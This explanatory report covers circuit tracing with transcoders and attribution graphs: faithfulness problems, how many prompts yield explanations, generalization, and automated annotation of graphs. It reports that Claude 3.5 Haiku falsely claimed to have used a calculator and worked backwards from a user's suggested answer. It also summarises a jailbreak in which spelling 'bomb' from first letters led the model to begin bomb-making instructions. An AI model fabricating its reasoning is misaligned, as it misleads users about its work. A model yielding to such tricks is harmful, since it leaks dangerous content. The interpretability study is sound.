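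Researchers demonstrated the danger with a network that they built by hand, so that they knew its true mechanism. It takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either +1 or −1, and determines whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* equals 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The values *g* and *h* do the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer combines the results:

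i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The answer *i* is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and the second layer can't produce the answer without the first layer's results.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, a CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. Four of its eight working features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. In effect, the CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A graph drawn from it would connect the inputs directly to the answer and show the intermediate results as having no effect on it. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps.

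The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. Each feature's term is tanh(c · ‖d‖ · f), where ‖d‖ is the length of its joined decoder vectors. This length grows more slowly than the number of layers the feature writes to. For example, four decoder vectors of length 1 have a combined length of √4 = 2. If c · f is 1, the penalty for one feature that writes to all four layers is tanh(2), or about 0.96, while the total for four separate features that write to one layer each is 4 × tanh(1), or about 3.05. Once an early feature is active, writing to later layers as well adds little to the penalty, and no training term favours keeping the original steps in the CLT.

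This is harder to show in a language model, where nobody knows the true mechanism in advance, but there is some indirect evidence. In CLTs for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the contribution of per-layer transcoders built up evenly over the whole model.

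A prompt from the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorized, shows how much the choice of transcoder can affect the explanation. The prompt lists what a user may do with the software, and the next word is "sell". In the per-layer graph, features that recognize a list of present-tense verbs combine with features that promote forms of "sell", which suggests that the model relies on general grammar and adds some memorized detail. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features and suggests that the model only looks up memorized text.

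Experiments partly support the per-layer account. Inhibiting the verb-list features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorized. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. They therefore affect the model well beyond one memorized passage, and the CLT missed them. The experiments don't establish which full graph matches the model more closely, and some intermediate steps in the per-layer graph might be artefacts of the transcoders.

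The concentration in early layers could also arise without skipped steps, because a CLT that correctly merged repeated features into one early feature would have more active features and stronger influence in its early layers. To tell a persistent concept from a skipped step, a researcher can block the information that passes between two layers of the original model. Most of the effect should survive if the later layer only strengthens what the earlier one wrote, but the behaviour should break down if the later layer transforms an intermediate result, as in the hand-built network.

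In the hand-built network, the CLT gives the correct answer for every valid input, but its graph wrongly predicts that blocking the intermediate results would leave the answer unchanged. The shortcut therefore matters even if, as some researchers would argue, shortcuts are harmless unless they lead to wrong predictions. An analyst who wants to know whether a language model worked something out or recalled it from memory needs to see the intermediate step, not only a correct prediction of the answer.

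### Later measurements

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for signs of unfaithfulness in public transcoders. They identified "neuron features", which read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron in the original MLP. These features were usually a small share of the dictionary, but they made up over half of all feature activity in the late layers of most transcoders they examined.

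At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the Jacobians of the per-layer transcoder and the MLP was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. The neuron features therefore accounted for nearly all of the measured agreement with the MLP's response to small changes in the input. It is hard to judge how poor a score of 0.3 is, because Olah argues that even a good transcoder should not match the full Jacobian.

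Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across layers and models. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation. This is weaker evidence than the result from the hand-built network, because a feature that correctly represents a concept spread over many neurons would also fail to resemble any one of them. They did not test the CLTs with interventions and state that two small CLTs are not enough for a firm conclusion.

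They also trained pairs of per-layer transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the features that appeared in both. Each dictionary had about a million features, but only about 22,000 matched closely, and these accounted for less than 14% of feature activity. Many of the nodes in any attribution graph made with transcoders might therefore be different if someone retrained the transcoder on the same data. An analyst could check whether an important step also appears with a second transcoder, but would have to train one first.

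The same paper casts doubt on reconstruction error as a measure of quality. A stand-in made of the most active neurons, with a small trained correction at each layer, reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did but came closer to the original model's output probabilities. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to match those probabilities, but it still shows that lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a closer match to the model's behaviour.

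*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found a related gap with a different kind of transcoder, one used to compare a reasoning model with the model it came from. The researchers replaced some of the reasoning model's layers with substitutes. When they trained the substitutes with an extra loss term, the bridging loss, the mixed model's predictions stayed close to the original reasoning model's. Without it, the substitutes still reproduced the internal activity accurately, but the mixed model's predictions were substantially worse. Ameisen and colleagues had hoped in 2025 that researchers could train directly for mechanistic faithfulness. The bridging loss is a step in that direction, though it tests whether layers are interchangeable, not whether they use the same steps.

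## How many prompts yield an explanation, and how far one explanation reaches

Testing whether a graph matches the model is only useful once the graph seems to explain something. The researchers who developed circuit tracing estimate that they did not get such a graph for most of the prompts they tried.

### The figure of about a quarter

In one sentence of the introduction to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They add that this share, the method's yield, is difficult to quantify precisely. They do not state how many prompts they tried, how they chose them, who judged the graphs or what counted as satisfying.

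Testing more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the success rate. If the researchers succeeded on 10 of 40 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. If they succeeded on 100 of 400, it runs from about 21% to 29%. Both intervals assume that the prompts were sampled at random, which they almost certainly were not.

The choice of prompts could have raised or lowered the quarter figure. Ameisen and colleagues list some of the prompts they used while developing the method, including the sequence "7 14 21 28 35" and a list that pairs things with their colours ("grass: green sky: blue") and ends with "strawberry:". They designed these prompts to exercise basic abilities such as factual recall and arithmetic. If most of the prompts behind the quarter figure were like these, the yield on ordinary requests is probably lower. But researchers also try prompts they expect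 to be difficult, which would lower the figure.

The missing criterion is a bigger problem, because two analysts could disagree about whether the same graph had taught them anything. "Satisfying insight" is also a much weaker standard than a full explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in their successful cases, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

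They then picked the published case studies from among the successes, and they call the result "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. They ran most of the validation experiments after choosing the cases, so the experiments are a fair check on each case but don't show that the cases are representative. Their remark that failed interventions were uncommon is limited in the same way, since they observed this on prompts where the method had already worked.

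### What the 260-prompt evaluation measured

Ameisen and colleagues systematically evaluated their graphs on the 18-layer research model. They took 260 short passages at random from a public text collection, filtering the target words as they had when testing the replacement model. In one passage, from a patent, the model has to predict "coupled" after "the optical fiber 104 is optically". In another, a line of dialogue, it has to predict "luck" after "Good". The researchers stopped at 260 because graphs take a lot of resources to generate.

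This is a much better sample than a set of hand-picked prompts, but the researchers scored the graphs, not how well anyone understood them. They calculated average path length and the completeness and replacement scores, which software can compute without a person looking at the graph. They say they still relied heavily on subjective evaluation to judge interpretability, and they did not try to measure whether their supernodes were coherent.

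A high score therefore doesn't mean that the explanation succeeded. A graph of "Good luck" might trace nearly all of its influence back to the prompt, yet the analyst might learn only that the model knows a common phrase. One automatic score can also improve while another gets worse. In the joint review of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues describe fine-tuning a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap between the two sets of predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

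### Where the researchers say the method fails

In the *Biology* paper, Lindsey and colleagues list six situations in which their graphs give no insight:

- **No single crucial token.** The reasoning runs over sentences or paragraphs, and it is often unclear which token to trace.
- **Long prompts.** The team had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens. Longer prompts can also produce more complicated graphs.
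- **Long chains of internal reasoning.** Losses compound from step to step, and the graph becomes harder to read.
- **Unusual prompts.** Error nodes dominate the graph when a prompt contains obscure names or disguised wording.
- **Questions about what the model did not do.** One example is why a model failed to refuse a harmful request, which depends on inactive features.
- **Copying.** The output repeats an earlier word, as in the "Aunt Sally" prompt.

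These categories cover a large part of what people ask language models to do. A request to summarize a report involves a long prompt, a lot of copying and usually no single crucial token. A hundred tokens is about 75 English words, shorter than many emails. Lindsey and colleagues do not say whether their figure of a quarter includes prompts of these kinds or only the prompts left after they had learned to avoid such cases. Either way, the figure can't be assumed to hold for the everyday traffic of a deployed model.

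### What a yield study would have to report

A proper study would draw prompts at random from a defined population, such as a month of user conversations. It would also need a rule, set before anyone sees a graph, for choosing which token to trace. If 25% of 260 prompts yielded an explanation, the 95% confidence interval would be about 20% to 31%, which is narrow enough to be useful.

A study of yield should measure success by a test that doesn't depend on the analyst's own satisfaction with the explanation. For example, the analyst could read the graph and write down how the answer will change if someone rewords the prompt or suppresses a group of features. A second researcher would then run the experiments. A control group would predict the results of the same experiments from the prompt alone, because a competent reader can often guess that a model asked about Dallas will represent Texas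 internally. The yield would be the share of prompts on which the graph improved the predictions. The study would also report how often two analysts agreed, how long each graph took and why the unsuccessful cases failed.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge in the *Biology* paper that they made no such comparison. They believe their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this answer subjective because they did not register their hypotheses in advance or run a blinded test. The joint review proposes related measurements for future work, including how long researchers take to form a correct hypothesis about a new behaviour with and without different tools.

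### What other groups found

In a joint review, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire report that several groups had reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings on smaller, open models. The groups' graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing and the groups could not interpret others. Gemma 2 2B, for example, also uses "Texas" as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, alongside a shortcut that skips this step.

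Some of the findings were new. Llama 3.2 1B has features that mark where a clause ends, and it uses them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", in which "the file" could be either the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Changing these features altered how the model continued the sentence. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. It found features that promote larger numbers only when the first year ends in a number near 11. It also found features that promote larger numbers whatever the first year was, and one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

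These replications show that the method works outside the company that invented it, but they do not provide a second estimate of how many prompts yield an explanation. The reviewers write that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" and block the important circuits, but they give no count. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, with no record of how many explained anything.

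### The same output from different computations

Even a successful graph explains only one prompt, so its value depends partly on how much it helps explain others. Similar outputs alone don't justify extending the explanation to another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues show this in the *Biology* paper with three maths questions in which Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the digit "8" at a crucial step.

In the first question, the model has to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. The graph shows it computing the square root of 64, which is 8. The second question replaces the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model has no direct way to calculate, and the user mentions getting 4 by hand. The graph shows the model working backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 and reporting the cosine as 0.8. In the third question, the user offers no answer. The model writes that it used a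 calculator and gives −0.8939, but the graph contains no sign of a calculation, which suggests the model guessed.

The researchers then tested how far the first two explanations reached by changing the user's suggested answer to 1, 2 or 3. The model's reasoning ended at the suggested number on the cosine question, but always at 4 on the square-root question. The researchers needed no new graphs, because the first two had already led to a prediction they could check by running the model. This way of extending an explanation takes the least work, but it confirms only the pattern of answers and not each step inside the model.

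### One concept split across many features

The opposite error is to assume that two prompts involve different mechanisms because their graphs contain different features. Feature splitting, in which a dictionary represents one concept as several narrower features, can cause this error. It occurs in the twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". An analyst who compared the graphs of two of those prompts might find different "say *during*" features in each and wrongly conclude that the model produces the word in two ways.

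A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general feature would otherwise cover. For example, a "US city" feature might represent every US city except New York and Los Angeles. A graph about New York would then lack that feature, even if the model treats New York like any other US city.

Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is a hierarchical dictionary that holds broad and narrow features together, and they point to early versions for sparse autoencoders. In the meantime, analysts group features by hand into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues say this takes a lot of labour, probably loses information and makes it harder to study whether a mechanism generalizes, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts.

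Comparing pruned graphs can show half as much overlap between prompts as checking which features were active. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of their diagrams, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

The best evidence that the three prompts share a mechanism came from a substitution experiment. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features in each language with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time. They had to raise the substituted features to about four times their usual activity to change the answer, so the match between prompts may not be exact.

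Because of feature splitting, Lindsey and colleagues regard the generalization they can detect as a lower bound.

### Planned rhymes in half the poems

Lindsey and colleagues also found features for another candidate, "habit", on the line break before the second line of the rhyming couplet that ends with "rabbit". These planned words affected the whole second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that the line could end in "habit". The same kind of intervention had no effect at any token other than the line break.

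The researchers found features for Haiku's planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the dictionary may lack features for some of the planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The graphs can't distinguish between these explanations, because the features would be absent in either case.

The researchers also activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its next line with that word in 70% of cases. The "green" feature came from a different poem, so at least some of the mechanism works across poems. However, the experiment measures how often the model uses a plan the researchers give it, not how often it makes one. The scoring may also have been loose, since one line the paper prints as a success for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare".

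Other work suggests that planning depends on the model's size. Lindsey and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no evidence of planning in small language models and tentative signs that larger ones look ahead more. The title of a later study of open models, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also suggests this pattern. A graph from one model is therefore weak evidence about planning in a model of another size.

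### Addition, where every case can be checked

Researchers can test an explanation of two-digit addition on every possible input, because pairing the numbers from 0 to 99 gives only 10,000 sums. Ameisen and colleagues ran all of them and plotted each feature's activity on a 100-by-100 grid, with one number along each axis. A diagonal band means the feature responds to sums of roughly a certain size, while a regular lattice of points means it responds to the last digits. The plot fully describes the feature's activity on this task, so the analyst doesn't have to guess its meaning from examples.

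For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main calculations in parallel. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. Both rely on "lookup-table features", which are active on particular combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

The researchers can explain why such features are necessary. Before its threshold, a feature's score for *a* + *b* is a sum of one part that depends on *a* and another that depends on *b*. It follows that

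score(1, 4) + score(2, 3) = score(1, 3) + score(2, 4)

Suppose a feature detected every sum equal to 5 in a single step. Both scores on the left would exceed the threshold, so at least one on the right would have to exceed it too. But 1 + 3 is 4 and 2 + 4 is 6, so the feature would respond to a sum that isn't 5. The model needs an intermediate step, and the lookup-table features provide it. This argument applies to all sums, so it supports a more general conclusion than any one graph could.

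The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that wasn't presented as arithmetic. In a list of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the end time of an observation that began at minute 6 and would last 38 or 39 minutes. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as the explanation implies.

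A feature can also have different effects on different prompts, so finding it on two prompts doesn't prove that it does the same thing in both. When Haiku evaluates (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, as they would in a simple sum. Other features detect that the expression continues, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result in reaching 27.

Researchers have not settled how the model adds, even with complete coverage of the inputs. The joint review describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes *x* + *y*. It cites evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Transcoder graphs of the same task contain lookup tables and no helix. The reviewers think transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, because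 training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible, because they see the features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method. They accept that some of the less important features could be artefacts.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

In principle, transcoders offer a way to study mechanisms without going prompt by prompt. Routes through attention heads depend on the prompt, but the route that stays in the residual stream does not. For that route alone, the earlier formula for the virtual weight between two features reduces to

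V(s → t) = Σₗ dₛ,ₗ · eₜ

Calculating the replacement model's global weights for every pair of features would give a wiring diagram that applies to all prompts.

The difficulty is interference, which arises because millions of features share one residual stream. Almost every pair of features has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. A weight between two features that are never active together has no effect on the model's behaviour, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues took a feature of the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games and listed its largest weights. A few connected it to related features, such as one for ultimate frisbee, but many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

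They then examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in this sample. Some pairs might be active together on other text, so the researchers treat this as only suggestive evidence of interference.

One remedy is to study a narrow domain. For addition, the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

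Another is to correct each weight according to how often the two features are active together. The researchers call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(s → t) = [average of (fₛ × fₜ) / average of fₜ] × V(s → t)

Here fₛ and fₜ are the activities of the source and the target, averaged over a large sample of tokens. The fraction in brackets is the source's average activity, weighted towards tokens where the target is more active.

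Suppose, with invented numbers, that the game feature has a weight of 0.5 to a "ball sports" feature and 3 to a "tax forms" feature. The game feature has an activity of 2 whenever "ball sports" is active and is inactive whenever "tax forms" is active. The TWERA values are then 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 0 × 3 = 0, so the correction removes the connection with the larger weight. On the real game feature, it removed many unrelated connections and kept the sensible ones.

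TWERA ranks some connections with weights close to zero near the top because their two features are often active together, so the ranking may reflect which topics occur together in text more than how the model's features are connected. It also misses inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so TWERA is zero even though the connection works. It could therefore miss the suppression of "can't answer" features by "known answer" features. The formula also covers only the residual stream, so it leaves out everything that attention heads carry between tokens.

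The researchers report some success with global connections beyond arithmetic. In Haiku, they saw that a general feature for harmful requests receives input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But they mostly found global connections harder to understand than graphs of single prompts.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two papers from 2026 tested how well circuits carry over from one set of inputs to another. Both used an older kind of circuit, made of whole attention heads and MLP layers and found by averaging over many prompts, so their results apply to attribution graphs only by analogy.

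Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, question the assumption that a model handles all examples of a task in the same way. They took four standard tasks and wrote 32 variants that changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant and checked whether it also preserved the model's behaviour on a related variant. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs:

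| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits worked on the other variant | 43 | 32% |
| Only one did | 86 | 63% |
| Neither did | 7 | 5% |

In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means the circuit fully preserves the model's preference for the right answer. The same circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The two sets of questions were worded almost identically, so an auditor would have had little reason to expect the explanation to fail.

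A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still mix different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems and box questions in one dataset and extracted a single circuit for Llama 3.1 8B. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, whereas the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. The combined circuit worked on both tasks because it contained parts of the mechanisms for each.

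Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the opposite pattern. The models' main task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, such as completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five small models. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but each worked on the other's inputs. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of performance. Repeating the extraction on tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so some of the variation came from the extraction procedure rather than the model.

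To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the rules relied on different components and found that the tests distinguished them. They did not look for differences between features inside a component, the level at which attribution graphs operate.

The two papers are compatible, since a change in word order or position may well require a different computation where a change in token frequency does not. Both also suggest that comparing diagrams is a poor way to tell whether the computation differs. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, on a scale where 1 means identical, the typical overlap between circuits was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one, so overlap was almost useless for predicting which of these explanations would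 carry over.

The closest equivalent of these transfer tests for attribution graphs is to take a group of features from one prompt and use it to change the answer on another, as Lindsey and colleagues did with synonyms, rhymes and the *Polymer* citation. An analyst claiming that one graph explains a whole class of prompts should run that test on prompts drawn at random from the class and report how often it fails.

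## Hours of expert work per graph, and how much of it can be automated

Software can compute and prune an attribution graph, but a person has to turn it into an explanation, which takes hours of skilled work even for a prompt of a few dozen words. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups automated parts of this work with language models and clustering software. The cheapest of their systems labels and groups features for less than a dollar a graph, though its groups can look sensible without capturing the mechanism.

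### What the analyst does

For the Dallas prompt, the work would consist of seven steps:

1. Choose the output token to explain, in this case "Austin".
2. Read the evidence on each important feature, which includes the passages on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
3. Give the feature a label, such as "Texas".
4. Group features that play the same role on this prompt into a supernode.
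5. Follow the strongest edges between the supernodes, from the output back to the prompt.
6. Form a hypothesis, for example that the model identifies the state before it names the capital.
7. Test the hypothesis by changing features in the original model.

Some features are quick to label. Ameisen and colleagues found that the easiest were in the early layers, where many respond to particular words, and in the late layers, where many promote particular words. Middle-layer features are more abstract, and an analyst may also have to look at their connections to work out what they do.

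How features should be grouped depends on the prompt. In the acronym example, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. Ameisen and colleagues put them in one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. On another prompt, the same three features might belong in separate groups. The researchers grouped features by the contexts that activated them, the tokens they promoted or their connections, depending on their claim about the mechanism. They tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

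This flexibility makes the diagrams easier to read, but it also lets the analyst's expectations influence them. One supernode in a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Ameisen and colleagues included it because part of what it responds to was relevant to the prompt, but another analyst could reasonably have left it out.

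A graph can also overturn the analyst's first hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the researchers who studied the rhyming couplet set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not plan ahead. They expected one path that made the last word fit the meaning and another that made it rhyme, but the graph showed the model preparing the rhyme in advance. An automatic system would have to detect unexpected results like this as well as label the features correctly.

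### How long it takes

Published estimates range from one hour to the "few hours" that Anthropic reports for prompts of tens of words. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) write that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, citing the Claude 3.5 Haiku paper. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) report that an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours per prompt, a figure that seems to come from a remark on a Neuronpedia podcast.

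None of these estimates is backed by a timed study, and they seem to cover different amounts of work. The annotation estimates cover labelling and grouping features, while Anthropic's figure is for understanding the circuit, which presumably also includes tracing paths and forming a hypothesis. The estimates are therefore compatible, but they aren't precise enough for a budget.

An analyst who finishes a graph in two hours can't have read every feature, so part of the skill is deciding which ones to ignore. In one of Patel and colleagues' experiments, the pruned graphs had about 585 features each, which would leave 12 seconds per feature. In 15 graphs annotated by hand, people had grouped an average of only 34 features.

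Newcomers would need longer. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface is fairly complex and takes time to master. Longer prompts would also take more time, since they activate more features. Anthropic expects to need a better method and a better way of making sense of the results, perhaps with help from AI, to trace the thousands of words in a modern model's written reasoning.

### Why labelling takes skill

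The feature for 6 + 9 shows how easily a reader could choose the wrong label. In many of the passages that activate it, the next number is likely to end in 5, so "sum ends in 5" would look like a reasonable label. To find the right one, the reader has to notice that the 5 comes from adding a 6 and a 9, which is harder in the *Polymer* citation because the number that ends in 9 isn't in the text.

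The wrong label would also hide a step in the explanation, because the model would appear to find the last digit without first looking up a particular combination of digits.

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels that a language model had written, but they generally found human labels more reliable. Language models have improved since then, but the addition features show that a better model may not be enough. The researchers could determine what each feature did on two-digit sums because they checked every case, rather than relying on a handful of passages.

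### Grouping features by their descriptions

The pipeline that Patel and colleagues built relies almost entirely on written descriptions. They tested it on Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders, which they call single-layer transcoders. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini first describes each feature, using five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes and suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

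1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes supernodes.
2. It reads the remaining descriptions in batches of 50 and assigns each feature to an existing supernode, a new one or none.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops irrelevant groups.

The cost depends on how many features survive pruning. A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05 and one with about 585 costs about $0.60, both far less than an hour of a researcher's time.

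Much of the human judgement now goes into writing the instructions. For example, the model must keep features for a concept apart from features that promote saying it, and must give each group a name of at most five words. It also may not create groups for grammatical patterns in the first phase. This keeps the diagrams readable, but it could hide something an auditor needs.

In one of Anthropic's case studies, for example, a prompt tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling out the word "bomb" from the first letters of other words, and the model began to give instructions for making one. Features that promote correct grammar and consistency pushed it to finish its sentence, and it refused only after that. A pipeline that used Patel and colleagues' instructions would probably leave these features ungrouped.

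The researchers compared the pipeline with people on the 15 hand-annotated graphs from the *circuit-tracer* library. A language model described each supernode, and a language model then took two tests. In the feature test, it saw ten feature descriptions and had to pick the one that belonged to the supernode. In the text test, it saw ten passages and had to pick the five that activated features in the supernode.

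| Groups made by | Feature test | Text test | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The pipeline's large lead on the feature test probably overstates the quality of its groups. The pipeline groups features by comparing their descriptions, and the test measures whether descriptions match. A person may have grouped two features because they have the same connections, which the descriptions don't mention. The test also takes its wrong options from ungrouped features in the same graph, and a person who stops after 34 features leaves many relevant ones ungrouped, which makes the wrong options harder to rule out. On the text test,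 which uses the passages instead of descriptions, people and the pipeline score about the same.

The researchers next tested whether the pipeline could find a step they expected. They wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and looked for a supernode that represented the right state or country. The pipeline found it for 97 prompts. For two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the pipeline had not grouped them. For the last, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their activity raised it, which is good evidence that these features matter. However, the task is easy, because anyone who reads the prompt can guess the missing step.

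### Searching a thousand graphs for surprises

Automated annotation also lets researchers look for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, annotated a graph for each and had a larger model, GPT-5.4, rate each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria. These included whether the traced model used a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and whether the mechanism differed from what a knowledgeable person would expect. The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs, read them themselves and found two interesting.

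In the first, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many of the active features related to rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. The full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", and the researchers suggest that the river features reflect planning. A simpler explanation is that the model was already treating "North Fork" as a river's name, which would activate river features without any plan for the words after "Fork".

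The second graph concerned an Academy Award for Best "Animated" film. It contained separate supernodes for competing award categories, such as documentaries, which suggests that the model represented several possible continuations at once.

Annotating the 1,000 graphs at $0.05 each would have cost about $50, plus the cost of scoring. People would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours, at one to two hours per graph. But the researchers don't report checking any of the 990 graphs they filtered out, so readers can't tell how many interesting ones the scoring missed. They also kept only passages where Gemma's top prediction matched the real next word, so the search could not find explanations for Gemma's mistakes.

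### Good scores for labels that explain little

The pipeline failed on addition, but still scored well on its own tests. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers. Most of the 1,885 supernodes had names that described digits or symbols in the prompt, such as "plus signs", or a general tendency to produce a number. A language model judged that only 12 of the names (under 1%) described an arithmetic mechanism. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test.

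The researchers conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group may reveal nothing about how the model works. For example, the label "digits" accurately describes a group of digit features, but it doesn't help an analyst understand how the model adds.

The labels may not fully explain this result. The parallel pathways for rough size and last digit were found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemma may add differently. Also, in the two graphs the paper shows, Gemma is predicting only the first digit of the answer, such as the 5 in 519, which hardly depends on the last digits of the two numbers. Even so, the pipeline ignores each feature's position and the edges between features, both of which can help an analyst tell a digit in the prompt from a step in the calculation.

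The pipeline also worked less well on ordinary neurons. On the 100 capital prompts, it found a group for 60% of transcoder features but only 22% of neurons. For Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" supernode. Using neurons avoids training a transcoder, but it seems to leave more for the analyst to interpret.

### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by what activates them and how they affect the output. The method builds on the same group's work on neuron circuits, and its main tests use the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Passages that activate a neuron show the text around one position, but the cause of the activity may be much earlier in the text. The researchers found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

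ADAG therefore calculates an attribution profile with two parts for each neuron on each prompt:

input attribution of token *i* = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token *j* = m · ∂sⱼ/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activity, xᵢ is the vector of a token in the prompt and sⱼ is the score of a candidate output token. The symbol ∂ marks a rate of change, so ∂m/∂xᵢ is how quickly the neuron's activity changes with the token's vector. The first part estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the second estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate's score.

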